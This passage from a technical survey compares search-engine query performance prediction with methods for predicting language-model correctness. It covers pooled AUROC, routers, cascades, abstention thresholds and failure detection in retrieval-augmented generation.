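Other predictors use variants of the query. In 2019 Zendel and colleagues pointed out that predictors ignored how well a query represents the information need. They combined a predictor's score for the query with its scores for other queries that express the same need:

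combined score = (1 − λ) × the query's score + λ × weighted average of the variants' scores

Variants get more weight if their results resemble those of the original query. The combined scores predicted search quality substantially better than scores from one query.

A search engine normally receives only one wording of a query, so any variants have to come from elsewhere. Earlier methods generated them, which can introduce unrelated subjects. Tian, Ganguly and MacDonald (2025), in *Revisiting Query Variants*, looked for them among real Bing queries. Their method finds queries similar to the original, then takes documents known to be relevant to those queries and looks for more queries that match the documents. In this way, "lead pipes water" could turn up "is old plumbing poisonous", even though the two share no words. Tian and colleagues report improvements of up to about 20% over the best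 methods with generated variants when predicting for neural retrievers. A follow-up, *RAQG-QPP* (2026), also gives the retrieved variants to a language model as context for writing new ones.

Averaging over variants probably improves the estimate of the topic's difficulty, which is what tests with one query per topic reward. But it also makes the scores for different wordings more alike. If λ is 1 and every query for a topic uses the same equally weighted set of variants, all the wordings get the same score, so the method can't help choose between them.

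### Pooled scores for language models

Tests of language models have the same problem when they pool questions of different difficulty. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly in one dataset and 30 of 100 in another. A predictor that can only recognize the dataset gives every question in the easy one a score of 0.9 and every question in the hard one a score of 0.3. In AUROC, a tied pair counts as half:

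| Right answer from | Wrong answer from | Pairs | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy dataset | Hard dataset | 90 × 70 = 6,300 | 6,300 |
| Easy dataset | Easy dataset | 90 × 10 = 900 | 450 |
| Hard dataset | Hard dataset | 30 × 70 = 2,100 | 1,050 |
| Hard dataset | Easy dataset | 30 × 10 = 300 | 0 |

The predictor is perfectly calibrated and has a pooled AUROC of 7,800 ÷ 9,600, or 0.81. But its AUROC within each dataset is 0.5, because it doesn't distinguish between any two questions in the same dataset.

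*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) found almost exactly this with real data. Giving every task the average difficulty of its benchmark produced an AUROC of 0.806, although this can't rank tasks within a benchmark. Even giving every task the same difficulty produced 0.715, presumably because the data included models of different ability. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) reports pooled scores but, for this reason, doesn't use them as its main results.

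Scoring each dataset separately solves only part of the problem, because questions within a dataset also differ in difficulty. With several answers to each question, we can compare right and wrong answers to the same question, much as Thomas and colleagues compared wordings of the same topic. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, expresses the relationship as:

pooled AUROC = λ × AUROC within questions + (1 − λ) × AUROC between questions

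Here λ is the share of right-wrong pairs in which both answers are to the same question. With only one answer per question, λ is zero, so the score reflects only comparisons between answers to different questions.

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, tested five models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science. One of their measures, the average gap between the model's most probable next token and its twentieth most probable, had an AUROC of 0.801 for answers to different questions but only 0.583 for answers to the same question. Because 99% of the pairs of answers came from different questions, the pooled AUROC was 0.799, which almost completely hides the weaker result.

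Some of this difference comes from questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong. These count when comparing questions but not when comparing answers to one question. Leaving these questions out reduced the score on a related measure, how well certainty ranks questions by success rate, from 0.740 to 0.666.

### How much a predictor can learn from the question alone

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, looked for features of a question that show whether it is likely to be answered correctly, without any information about the model. One is the question's type, since a yes-or-no question is easier to get right by luck. Another is its subject, since a model may be better at science than at history. Some datasets also have incomplete answer keys. One key lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's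 field, so a model that gives another of his fields gets no credit.

To measure the combined effect, they compared a text classifier with a probe on the hidden states of Llama 3 8B, much as Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues did. The classifier used a small text encoder, which has 23 million parameters and probably knows few of the answers. Then they removed some of the shortcuts, by leaving out yes-or-no questions, by keeping the subjects in the training and test sets separate, or both. The AUROCs were:

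| Questions | Text encoder | Probe | Text encoder, fewer shortcuts | Probe, fewer shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| HotpotQA | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Mintaka | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Explain (long answers) | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.69 |

Here too, much of the probe's success could be matched using only the question's text. But with fewer shortcuts, the probe's lead grew on ParaRel and HotpotQA and stayed about the same on Mintaka, which suggests that it also used information about the model. On long answers, its lead shrank by more than half. Where the test used new subjects, part of the drop may also have come from the usual difficulty of transferring a trained predictor, rather than from losing a shortcut.

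A small encoder is a weak baseline because it may miss aspects of difficulty that a larger model would detect. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) instead compared a model's own hidden states with those of other language models. They trained probes on the states of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to predict whether a given model would answer correctly. On the full test sets, a model's own states had no general advantage. Gemma's states had a small advantage in predicting its own results on factual questions, but they were also usually the best for predicting the other models' results.

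This doesn't rule out self-knowledge, because two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. A probe that detects whether one model will answer correctly will therefore usually be right about the other. Ashuach and colleagues repeated the test on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. A model's own states now did better on factual questions, by 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC when averaged over layers, but had no advantage on mathematics.

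Choosing these questions favours a model's own states, because any sign in the other model's states that it knows the answer is now misleading. This makes the size of the advantage hard to interpret. The result is still evidence that hidden states contain something specific to each model, because otherwise there would be no such sign. It makes sense that this would apply more to facts than to mathematics, since two models may have memorized different facts, while a long calculation is hard for both.

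Training a model to predict its own results doesn't seem to give it much advantage either. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) describes training Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B to predict their own and each other's correctness. When they could see the answers, Qwen was better than Llama at predicting both models' results. For several other kinds of self-report, *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) found that a simple probe on the model's input, before any layer had processed it, did as well as the model itself.

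Hidden states also seem to represent difficulty for people more clearly than difficulty for the model. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), probes predicted difficulty for people with Spearman correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 and the model's success rate with 0.40 to 0.64. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) found a similar gap, with 0.88 for human ratings of competition problems and 0.58 for difficulty based on language models' attempts at school problems. Noise may explain part of both gaps, since a success rate from a few attempts is a rough estimate.

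### Whether a particular attempt will succeed

A predictor that measures exactly how hard a question is for a particular model may still not detect whether the current attempt is going well. Published probes on the early part of a model's reasoning have AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.95, but Bulut showed that difficulty alone can produce such scores. In 192,315 answers from DeepSeek-R1, the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem predicted success with an AUROC of 0.873, although 92% of the problems had only one other attempt.

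Bulut also reconstructed a published probe that reads a model's hidden states four tokens into its answer. Across 128 mathematics problems, its AUROC was 0.849. Within the 22 problems that had enough right and wrong answers, it was 0.496, no better than guessing. A new probe trained to compare attempts at the same problem reached at most 0.556. The exceptions were three problems on which the model rarely failed. On two of them, the failed answers were much shorter because the model had answered without reasoning.

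Reading more of the answer may help. Zhou and colleagues found that certainty near the start was almost useless for telling which of several answers to a question was right, while certainty near the end was somewhat informative, with an AUROC of 0.633 for the tokens of the final answer. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) tested a probe on a small model's first 48 tokens of reasoning about logic puzzles. Given a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time, though with only 73 pairs the true rate could be anywhere from about 64% to 84%. A language model that read the same 48 tokens as text did about as well, so much of this information was available in the text itself.

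*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reports more favourable results for stated confidence. Among questions with the same difficulty score, stated confidence separated right from wrong attempts with an AUROC of 0.74 across nine benchmarks and four models. A method that also used records of the model's past attempts reached 0.79. But these comparisons can involve different questions, and two questions with the same score may not be equally hard for a particular model. The paper attributes the records' benefit to information about how hard a question is for that model.

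### Rewording prompts

A language model may answer one wording of a question correctly and another incorrectly. *VAP3* (2025) predicts which prompts will succeed, using a method explicitly based on QPP. It uses PromptSET, a collection of trivia and multi-step questions, each with about nine rewordings written by Llama 3.1. Earlier work on PromptSET found that when the model answered the original question correctly, it was likely to answer the rewordings correctly too. This resembles the strong effect of the topic in search.

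Some of the rewordings change the question. For example, one variant of "Which Monkee was born in Maryland but grew up in Washington DC?" mentions only a connection to the nation's capital and omits the birthplace. If the model answers the two prompts differently, the cause may be the missing information rather than sensitivity to wording.

VAP3 pairs the prompt with each of its variants, uses BERT to estimate the chance of success from each pair, and averages the estimates. Training also includes slightly altered prompts, so that trivial changes affect the prediction less. Its accuracy was 69.3% on trivia and 73.0% on the multi-step questions, compared with 64.8% and 71.0% for BERT-PE, a similar method without variants. Measures adapted from search, such as the clarity score, mostly performed close to chance. Here they compared the text of the prompts, not the model's answers, so their poor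 results are not evidence against checking whether the answers agree.

The improvement is less convincing than it looks. If the paper calculated its scores in the usual way, VAP3's results imply that Llama answered 67% of the trivia prompts correctly, while BERT-PE's imply 46%, so the two methods may not have been tested on the same data. Always predicting success would have been right for 67% of the prompts in VAP3's trivia test, only about two points below VAP3. On the multi-step questions, where VAP3's results imply a success rate of 23%, always predicting failure would have beaten VAP3.

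The scores also pool all the questions, so they don't show whether VAP3 can pick the better of two wordings. PromptSET has the labels to test this, because it records whether the model answered each wording correctly. Like the search predictors that average over variants, VAP3 may give all the wordings of a question similar scores.

Comparing the answers to different wordings has better support. In *Just Rephrase It!* (2024), Yang, Chen and Pitas asked a model several rewordings of a question and measured its confidence by the similarity of its answers, which improved calibration. Rewording can expose an error that repeated sampling misses if the error depends on one phrasing. Neither method can expose an error that the model always repeats.

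### When difficulty is enough

For some purposes, it doesn't matter why a predictor works. In the example with two datasets, the model gets 40% of all 200 questions wrong. If it declines every question from the hard dataset, it still answers half of the 200, and its error rate falls to 10%. Bulut likewise notes that the results on difficulty don't undermine systems that use difficulty to decide which model should handle a question.

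Zhou and colleagues used difficulty to decide how many answers to generate. Their baseline always generates 256 answers and takes the most common one. Their own system stops once 32 answers have passed a threshold of certainty over their first 1,000 tokens, or after 256 answers, so it usually uses less compute on easy questions. It generated 82% fewer tokens than the baseline, while accuracy fell from 78.7% to 78.4%. Giving more weight to answers with high certainty near the end then raised accuracy to 79.5%. Much of the reduction in tokens may have been possible without any prediction, since 256 answers is far more than most questions need.

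Other uses require more specific information. Thomas and colleagues point out that extra processing can improve a poor query but is wasted if the topic is hard, and that a searcher needs different advice in each case. To choose between two wordings of the same question, or two answers to it, a predictor has to detect differences that don't come from the question. Deciding whether to pass a question to a larger model requires an estimate of whether that model would do better. If the question is hard for every model, the larger one may cost more and still get it wrong.

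Estimates of difficulty are also less useful when the questions are similar. Knowing that medical questions are harder than trivia can help a general chatbot decide when to decline to answer, but it can't help a service that receives only medical questions.

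## How accurate a predictor must be before acting on it helps

Changing how a search engine handles a query can improve bad results but also worsen good ones. The system gains only if its predictor selects enough of the queries that the change will help and avoids enough of those it will harm. A predictor's correlation with search quality doesn't show whether it is accurate enough to do this.

### Selective query expansion

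Search researchers studied this problem mainly with automatic query expansion, in which the system runs a query, adds words from the top-ranked documents to it, and searches again. If the top results for "lead pipes water" are about poisoning, the system might add "plumbing" and find more relevant documents. If they are about who will lead the water company, it might add "chairman" and make the results worse. In selective query expansion, the system expands only the queries whose first results it predicts to be good.

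*Query Performance Prediction* (Hauff, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2010) cites studies in which query expansion improved average results but harmed 20 to 40% of queries. The reported gains from expanding selectively were small, although leaving the harmed queries alone should have helped a lot. In one experiment, mean average precision (MAP) was 0.252 when the system expanded every query and 0.256 when it expanded selectively. In another, the gain was 0.001. The better results included a rise from 0.201 to 0.212, and one from 0.220 to 0.236 with a method that brought no improvement on a second set of queries.

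These experiments couldn't show whether the predictors were too inaccurate or the approach was wrong. To find out, Hauff and colleagues made artificial predictors whose accuracy they could set. They took the true order of the queries by AP and shuffled it until its Kendall's tau with the original fell in a chosen range. They used 16 ranges, from 0.10–0.15 to 0.85–0.90, and made 1,000 rankings for each.

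They simulated the expansion too. Starting from the AP scores of real TREC runs, they raised the score of every query above a cut-off in the true order and lowered the rest. They kept only cases where expanding every query raised MAP by 15 to 30% and perfect selection raised it by at least another 3%. Pairing 500 such cases with 1,000 rankings gave 500,000 trials at each level of accuracy. A trial succeeded if selective expansion beat expanding every query.

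In some versions they added exceptions, which were high-ranking queries that expansion harmed. The table shows the tau needed for different success rates with 50 queries, when the cut-off was halfway down the list:

| Exceptions | Success in 25% of trials | In 50% | In 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 10% of queries | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| 20% | 0.45 | 0.80 | never |
| 30% | never | never | never |

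The best real predictors of the time reached a tau of about 0.55. They were accurate enough for the ideal case, but with 10% exceptions they would have succeeded only about half the time. With 30% exceptions, even the most accurate artificial predictors failed in more than three quarters of the trials. A perfect ranking by difficulty doesn't identify the good queries that expansion will harm. Some earlier studies had found that expansion harmed the very best queries because the extra words diluted excellent results.

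The exact thresholds depend on the simulation. Expanding every query was a strong baseline because it already raised MAP by at least 15%. If expansion had helped less on average, a less accurate predictor might have beaten that baseline.

### When a lower correlation leads to better decisions

Hauff and colleagues also gave an example with 18 queries, in which expansion helps the 12 best and harms the six worst. The system expands the 12 queries that its predictor ranks highest. Two of their predicted rankings had the tau values and numbers of wrong decisions below, and the orders shown here produce the same figures:

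| Predicted order, by true rank | Tau | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 12 down to 1, then 18 down to 13 | −0.06 | 0 |
| 1 to 6, then 13 to 18, then 7 to 12 | 0.53 | 12 |

The ranking with a tau of −0.06 puts every query in the wrong place but on the right side of the cut-off. The ranking with a tau of 0.53 has many more pairs in the right order, but using it means expanding all six queries that expansion harms and leaving out six that it would help. Another ranking, with a tau of 0.49, led to only four wrong decisions. Tau depends on the order of every pair of queries, while the decision depends only on which side of the cut-off each query is on.

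### Counting repairs and harm

A predictor can be better than chance and still not be worth using. Suppose a system fails on 25% of queries, and an intervention repairs 40% of the failures but spoils 10% of the successes. If the system intervenes on all of 100 queries, it repairs 10 failures and spoils 7.5 successes, which raises the success rate by 2.5 percentage points.

Now suppose it intervenes only when a predictor flags the query. If the predictor flags a share *t* of the failures and a share *f* of the successes, the gain in percentage points is

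10*t* − 7.5*f*

| Predictor | t | f | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| More accurate | 0.5 | 0.2 | 3.5 |
| Less accurate | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.75 |
| Perfect | 1 | 0 | 10 |

The less accurate predictor flags failures more often than successes, so it contains some information, but the system would do better to ignore it and intervene every time. For a predictor that either flags or doesn't, AUROC is (1 + *t* − *f*) ÷ 2, which gives 0.65 for the more accurate predictor and 0.55 for the less accurate one.

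Whether intervening helps also depends on how often the system fails, so an intervention that helps a weak system can harm a better one. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) gives the condition for intervening to help on average: the failure rate must be above *d* ÷ (*r* + *d*), where *r* is the share of failures repaired and *d* the share of successes spoiled. Here *r* is 0.4 and *d* is 0.1, so the failure rate must be above 20%. If the system failed on only 15 of 100 queries, intervening every time would repair 6 failures and spoil 8.5 successes.

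That paper studied language model agents paired with a critic, a second model that could interrupt an agent that seemed likely to fail. Even in favourable conditions, an analysis with an ideal critic put the possible gain at only about 1 to 3 percentage points. The paper recommends a small pilot to estimate *r* and *d* before deploying such a critic.

The formula 10*t* − 7.5*f* also assumes that the flagged failures are as easy to repair as the others. This assumption is wrong for a predictor that mainly flags failures the intervention can rarely repair. Suppose the intervention repairs only 20% of the failures that the more accurate predictor flags and 60% of those it misses. The overall repair rate is still 40%, and the predictor detects failures as well as before, but the gain from acting on it falls from 3.5 points to 1.

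### Choosing among search systems

Hauff and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they used artificial predictors to choose among four search systems for each query. When the best system's MAP was no more than 5% above the worst's, a tau of 0.1 was enough to beat the best single system in half the trials. When the gap was 50 to 55%, the same result required a tau of 0.4 with 50 queries, or 0.3 with 150. Statistically significant improvements required a higher tau, up to 0.7 with 50 queries.

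Choosing among similar systems leaves room for error, because a wrong choice does little harm on average and right choices can improve results a lot. In the sets of four similar systems with 50 queries, the best single system had an average MAP of 0.245, and picking the right system for each query would have given 0.328.

However, the simulation probably made the task too easy. Hauff and colleagues used a separate random ranking for each system, so each ranking contained some information about how that particular system would do. A real predictor can reach the same tau just by recognizing queries that are hard for every system, which doesn't help to choose between systems.

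Santra, Basuchowdhuri and Ganguly (2026), in *Breaking Flat*, measured the difference. They tested 13 predictors on eight search systems and 97 queries over web passages, and calculated tau in two ways. One compares different queries on the same system, as usual, and the other compares different systems on the same query. With AP as the measure of success, the results included:

| Predictor | Ordering queries | Ordering systems |
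|---|---|---|
| NQC | 0.381 | 0.085 |
| BERT-QPP | 0.209 | 0.117 |
| WIG | 0.125 | 0.032 |

All 13 predictors were worse at ordering systems. The best result, 0.117, means ordering about 56% of pairs of systems correctly. NQC's 0.381 would have been enough for nearly every case in the 2010 simulation, but it reflects very little ability to choose a system. Part of the problem may be that systems produce scores on different scales, so an NQC value from BM25 isn't directly comparable with one from a dense retriever. BERT-QPP avoids this because it doesn't use the scores.

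A system can also use predictions without making an all-or-nothing choice. Santra, Basuchowdhuri and Ganguly (2026), in *Beyond Correlations*, combined the results of the same eight systems by adding up each document's scores, and gave more weight to systems with better predictions. AP was:

| Weights | 2019 queries | 2020 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.500 | 0.520 |
| RSD (spread of scores, averaged over random samples of the list) | 0.523 | 0.534 |
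| NQC | 0.517 | 0.532 |
| BERT-QPP | 0.498 | 0.514 |

RSD's improvements of 4.6% and 2.7% are modest, but most of the 13 predictors helped at least slightly. BERT-QPP was the best at ordering systems, yet it made the results slightly worse in both years. The weights here have to be the right size as well as in the right order.

Santra and colleagues conclude that a predictor's usual correlation is a poor guide to its practical value, but their evidence supports a milder conclusion. They ranked the 13 predictors by correlation with AP and by the AP of the combined results. The tau between the two rankings was 0.48 for the 2019 queries and 0.68 for the 2020 queries, which means the rankings agreed on about three quarters of the pairs of predictors in 2019 and more in 2020. In 2019, NQC had the highest correlation (0.386), while RSD gave the best combined results and had nearly the same correlation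 (0.380).

### Language model routers and simple baselines

A language model router chooses a model for each question before any model has answered, usually to save money by sending easy questions to a cheap model. To be worth using, it should beat both the best single model that costs no more and a random mix of models at the same cost. Suppose a cheap model answers 60% of questions correctly at $1 per thousand, and a strong model answers 80% correctly at $9. Sending half the questions to each at random gets 70% right for $5 per thousand, so a router that gets 68% right at that price is worse than choosing at random.

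Researchers also compare routers with a perfect predictor, or oracle, which picks a model that answers correctly whenever there is one. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMRouterBench*, collected results from 33 models on 21 datasets to make these comparisons. Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, quote average scores from that benchmark and ran their own tests on eight small models. The gains are in percentage points over the best single model:

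| Test | Best single model | Best router's gain | Perfect predictor's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMRouterBench | 68.0% | 3.9 | 23.6 |
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 87.3% | 1.4 | 9.7 |
| Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | 65.7% | 2.6 | 28.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 66.0% | 1.5 | 20.0 |

The routers achieve 7 to 17% of the possible gain. In a stricter analysis of 11 fixed policies, including three trained routers, Shihab and colleagues couldn't rule out that the best policy did no better than the best single model.

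Among the 13 leading models in Li and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-5 was the best on its own. The best routers had up to 4% higher accuracy than GPT-5, or matched it at up to 31.7% lower cost. Several other routers never matched it. OpenRouter's commercial router, which chooses from its own set of models, was 24.7% less accurate than GPT-5.

The perfect predictor is a somewhat unfair standard, because it benefits from luck. Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, gives the example of ten models that each have a 10% chance of answering a question correctly. If their chances are independent, at least one will be right 65% of the time, but a router that must pick one model can't do better than 10%. With 11 open models, Chen estimated that this effect added 0.4 points to the perfect predictor's score on school mathematics, 3.5 on competition mathematics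 and 5.1 on graduate-level science. Luck therefore seems to explain only part of the gap.

In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. The top five methods differed by an average of 0.22 points, and the best ones were 10.6 to 29.4 points below a perfect predictor. A very simple method, which finds the most similar questions in the training data and picks the model that did best on those, performed about as well as the best ones.

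Lu and colleagues found that routers mostly learn which models are good overall. This works on most questions, but not on those that only a few models can answer. These questions made up 9 to 43% of the benchmarks and accounted for 53 to 81% of the gap. Training on more than ten times as many questions, using a larger text encoder and adapting it to the task raised accuracy by only 1.24 points on average. Lu and colleagues suggest giving routers the beginning of a model's answer as well as the question.

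More recent commercial routers also did badly against random mixing. Wang, White and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, tested six of them in 14 settings on 800 questions and tasks. Their baseline sent questions at random to Gemini 3.7 Flash or Claude Opus 5, in the proportion that matched the router's cost. Thirteen of the 14 settings were significantly less accurate than the baseline, by 1.4 to 10.5 points. The exception, a router the researchers had fitted to their own training data, was 1.0 point lower, within the margin of error.

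The choice of models explains much of this result. Gemini 3.7 Flash was only 1.6 points less accurate than Opus 5 and cost 96% less, so there was little to gain from routing between them. Wang and colleagues' own router for the same two models also did no better than random mixing. But the choice of models doesn't fully explain the commercial routers' results, because none of them beat random mixing even when the mix was limited to the models available to that router.

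### Why the hardest questions may be the wrong ones to pass on

It seems natural to send the hardest questions to the strongest model, but that model may fail on them too. To show where it helps most, Wang and colleagues use a standard formula from educational testing, in which a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty *d* correctly with probability

1 ÷ (1 + exp(*d* − θ))

For a cheap model with an ability of 0 and a strong one with an ability of 2, this gives:

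| Difficulty | Cheap model | Strong model | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 88% | 98% | 10 |
| 1 | 27% | 73% | 46 |
| 4 | 2% | 12% | 10 |

A predictor that perfectly ranked questions by difficulty would first send the strong model the questions in the bottom row, which it usually gets wrong too. A predictor that flags mostly hopeless cases has the same problem.

The test data showed the same pattern. Wang and colleagues ranked questions by the share of models that failed them, then moved one fifth of the questions from a cheap model to an expensive one. Moving the second-hardest fifth raised accuracy by 6.3 points more than moving the hardest fifth. The hardest questions also tended to have the longest answers, which cost more to generate. When the cheap model was the much weaker gpt-oss-20b, routing with perfect knowledge of difficulty did worse than random mixing at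 every budget.

Wang and colleagues still think routers should send the hardest questions to the strong model, because users would want the best available attempt. Their tests mostly grade answers as right or wrong, so they can't show whether a strong model's failed attempt is more useful than a cheap model's.

### Artificial predictors for cascades

In a cascade, the cheap model answers first, and the system passes the question to a stronger model if a confidence score is too low. The system then has to run both models, but its predictor can use the cheap model's answer. Passing a question on can correct an error, but it can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. *OrchSLM* (2026) reports this trade-off for a router that chose among the answers of small models. When the models disagreed more, the router corrected more errors but also replaced more correct answers with wrong ones.

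*Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) comes closest to repeating the 2010 simulation for language models. With real confidence scores, cascades of two models beat the best affordable single model by 2.1 to 8.2 points on five benchmarks. Most routers gain less, though they are compared with a different baseline. Allowing more than two models brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons.

Bouchard then replaced the real scores, which had AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.80, with artificial ones that had AUROCs of 0.5 to 0.9. With an AUROC of 0.5 or 0.6, allowing a third model reduced accuracy on every benchmark. At 0.9, it improved accuracy on four of the five, by 0.4 to 1.1 points. The tau of 0.4 that expansion needed in the ideal case corresponds to an AUROC of 0.70, but a threshold for one intervention doesn't apply to another.

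Bouchard also varied what the artificial scores measured while keeping the AUROC at 0.9. In one version, a score depended only on whether the current model's own answer was right. In another, it depended as much as possible on how many of the other models failed the question. The table shows the average gain over passing on the same number of questions at random, in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Score based on the model's own answer | Score based mostly on shared difficulty |
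|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 5.7 | 2.0 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 3.9 | −1.1 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 3.2 | −1.8 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 5.3 | −0.1 |

A predictor with an AUROC of 0.9 can therefore do worse than choosing at random. As with the exceptions in query expansion, making the predictor better at detecting failure doesn't solve this problem.

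Bouchard derived a formula that explains the result. Let *a* be the cheap model's accuracy and *b* the strong model's. Let A be the AUROC of the confidence score for the cheap model's answers, and B its AUROC for the strong model's answers to the same questions. Averaged over all possible thresholds, the gain over random choice is

*a*(1 − *a*)(A − 0.5) − *b*(1 − *b*)(B − 0.5)

Suppose the cheap model is right 60% of the time and the strong one 80%:

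| Score | A | B | Average gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks shared difficulty | 0.9 | 0.9 | 9.6 − 6.4 = 3.2 |
| Tracks the cheap model's own errors | 0.8 | 0.6 | 7.2 − 1.6 = 5.6 |

The score with the lower AUROC for the cheap model's answers leads to better decisions, much as the ranking with the lower tau did in the 18-query example. A developer could measure both AUROCs on a sample of questions that both models have answered.

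Bouchard mainly asked how many models a cascade should use, not how accurate a predictor must be before a cascade is worthwhile. Unlike the 2010 experiment, this one used real answers from both models, so it measured actual harm without assuming who benefits. *Calibrate, Then Route* (2026) offers a looser parallel. It describes adding errors to predictions of answer length, which a system used to divide work among servers. Errors of up to 150% made no real difference, so a rough estimate was enough for that task, but the task didn't involve predicting wrong answers.

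### Deciding not to answer

Declining a question can't repair a failure or turn a success into an error. It avoids the cost of a wrong answer and gives up the benefit of a right one. Suppose a right answer is worth one point, a wrong answer loses *c* points, and declining scores zero. If *p* is the probability of being right, answering has an expected score of *p* − *c*(1 − *p*), so the model should answer when

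*p* > *c* ÷ (1 + *c*)

This threshold is 50% when the penalty for an error equals the reward for a right answer, as in the AA-Omniscience index, and 80% when the penalty is four times the reward. To apply the rule, a system needs calibrated probabilities, not just a good ranking.

Take the more accurate predictor from the earlier example, which flags half the failures and a fifth of the successes. Out of 100 questions, a model that always answers gets 75 right and 25 wrong. If it declines the flagged questions, it gets 60 right and 12.5 wrong:

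| | Error rate among answers | Score, c = 1 | Score, c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 25% | 50 | −25 |
| Declines flagged questions | 17% | 47.5 | 10 |

The error rate falls, but at *c* = 1 the score gets worse, because the predictor flags 15 right answers and only 12.5 wrong ones. At *c* = 4 the same predictor turns a harmful system into a useful one. Whether a predictor is good enough to decide when to decline depends as much on the penalty for an error as on the predictor's AUROC.

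Studies of models that decline to answer some questions often report accuracy only on the questions the model answers. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026), for example, compares methods on two small Llama models as the share of questions answered varies from 10% to 90%, and its own method has the highest accuracy across that range. This measure is fair for comparing predictors that decline equally often, but it leaves out the value of the correct answers the model withheld.

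*FinExam-10K* (2026) tested a system on financial questions and measured its accuracy among the accepted answers separately from its accuracy over all the questions. It also counted how many answerable questions the system wrongly rejected. Another test used a check that flagged implausible answers for revision, and counted how many wrong answers this corrected and how many right answers it made wrong. None of the paper's three exploratory methods, which included declining to answer and checking answers, reliably improved accuracy over all the questions.

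## Systems that search and then generate

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system finds documents for a question, and a language model answers with those documents in its prompt. The model can then use material that is newer than its training data or private to one company. But a wrong answer can come from the document collection, the search or the model, and each needs a different fix.

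Suppose someone asks a water company's assistant for the legal limit on lead in tap water, which changed recently. The assistant could fail in at least four ways:

| What goes wrong | Example | Predictor that could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| The collection lacks the answer | Nobody added the new regulation | A missing-content detector |
| The search misses it | The regulation is there but says "Pb", not "lead" | A post-retrieval predictor, or relevance labels for the results |
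| The model ignores or misreads the document | It gives the limit for copper | A check of whether the documents support the answer |
| The model answers from memory | It gives the old limit, learned in training | A comparison of its answers with and without the documents |

The model's confidence would be little help with the last failure, because it may have learned the old limit very well. But its memory is the best source available when the search finds nothing useful and the model has learned the right limit.

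### Questions the collection can't answer

Search researchers worked on the first failure long before RAG. In 2004 a group at IBM's laboratory in Haifa built a predictor that runs the full query, then runs each of its words as a separate query, and counts how many of the top ten documents each pair of lists shares. Yom-Tov, Fine and colleagues (2004), in *Juru at TREC 2004*, found that good queries are those where most of the words contribute something to the final results. For "lead pipes water", the counts might be:

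| Overlap for "lead", "pipes", "water" | Likely situation |
|---|---|
| 4, 3, 5 | Some documents fit the whole query |
| 9, 0, 0 | One word dominates the results |
| 1, 0, 1 | The words lead to different documents, and few fit the whole query |

One TREC query was about how the Chunnel, the tunnel between Britain and France, had affected the British economy and way of life. Many irrelevant documents contained "British", "life" and "economy", and the search failed to focus on the tunnel. The group trained its predictor on the overlaps and on how many documents contained each word. For the better of its two versions, Kendall's tau between the predictions and average precision was 0.28 for short queries and 0.36 for long ones on news, but only 0.12 and 0.20 on web pages.

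In 2005 the group applied the same idea to missing-content detection, which identifies queries for which the collection has no relevant documents. A search engine could then display a warning to the user, or its owners could add documents on the subject. A simple way to test such a detector, which would also work for RAG, is to delete all the known relevant documents for some topics and check whether the detector's scores for those topics fall.

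Low overlap can mean either that the content is missing or that the query uses the wrong words. Trying several wordings could help distinguish the two, since a query that fails in every wording is more likely to be about something the collection lacks.

A word-matching engine can detect when nothing matches a query. *Characterizing, predicting, and handling web search queries* reports that users were dissatisfied at least 88.5% of the time after a query with no matches. But a dense retriever normally returns the nearest documents however far away they are, so a RAG system built on one will put something in the prompt even if the collection has nothing on the subject.

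### Predicting whether documents help and whether the answer is good

*Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald, 2026) applies search predictors to two targets. The first is answer quality, measured by word overlap with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1. The second is the usefulness of the documents, which is the answer's score with the documents minus its score without them. If a model scores 0.5 from memory and 0.8 with documents, their usefulness is 0.3. Usefulness is negative if the documents make the answer worse.

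The researchers used questions from Natural Questions, documents from Wikipedia, and a compressed version of Llama 3 8B. They tried three search systems: BM25, BM25 with results reordered by the neural reranker MonoT5, and the dense retriever E5. They fitted a linear regression to combine the predictors on 8,757 questions and tested it on another 3,610.

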